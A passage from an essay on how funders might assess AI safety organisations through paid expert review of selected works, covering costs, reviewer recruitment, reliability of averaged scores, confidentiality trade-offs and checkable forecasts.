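Suppose ten safety organisations apply for a total of $10 million, and the funder asks each for three works in any format. At ODYSSEY's rate of $850 a work, reviews of all 30 would cost $25,500. At the $3,000 a work that the Alignment Journal's founders consider reasonable, they would cost $90,000, still less than 1% of the amount requested. The funder's staff would also need time to choose reviewers and understand their reports.

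Finding the experts may be harder than paying them. At 2.5 reviews per work, the funder needs 75 reviews, or 25 reviewers if each does three. Reviewers should not have close ties to the organisation they assess, and several may be applying for the same money. For work on agency or decision theory, the funder would probably have to recruit philosophers, economists and mathematicians from outside the field and pay them to learn the background.

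Additional readers make the result more consistent, but each one adds less. If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of *r*, then the average scores of two separate groups of *k* reviewers should have a correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The 2014 NeurIPS reviews suggest that *r* is about 0.5. The correlation rises to 0.75 with three reviewers in each group and to 0.86 with six. At ODYSSEY's average of $300 a review, the second and third reviewers cost $600 and raise the correlation by 0.25. The next three cost $900 and raise it by 0.11, so three reviewers are a sensible number for most works. Adding reviewers does not correct a prejudice they all share, which is a reason to choose reviewers from different traditions.

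In return, the funder gets separate assessments of the work's correctness, insight and relevance. No organisation loses credit because a database missed its work. The readers may also find a mistake that counting papers or citations would not reveal, and the organisation can then fix it.

A funder that relies on confidential reviews gives up some fairness and openness. Anyone can check a citation total, but applicants have to trust an opinion they can't see, as critics complained after Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI. Publishing the assessments, with names where reviewers agree, would address much of that complaint. But some reviewers would then be less frank, especially junior researchers who may later want a job at the organisation they criticised.

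Three chosen works also tend to show an organisation's best research rather than its typical research. A funder who wants to know what the next million dollars will buy could add one recent work picked at random. Even then, readers would be judging finished research, while the grant would pay for new work, as it did with MIRI in 2017.

A funder could learn more about which readers' judgment to rely on by asking them for forecasts that can be checked later. A reader might give a 60% chance that another team will reproduce an experiment within two years, or a 20% chance that anyone will answer a stated objection to a theory. After a few rounds of grants, the funder would know whose forecasts had been accurate and could give those readers' opinions more weight.
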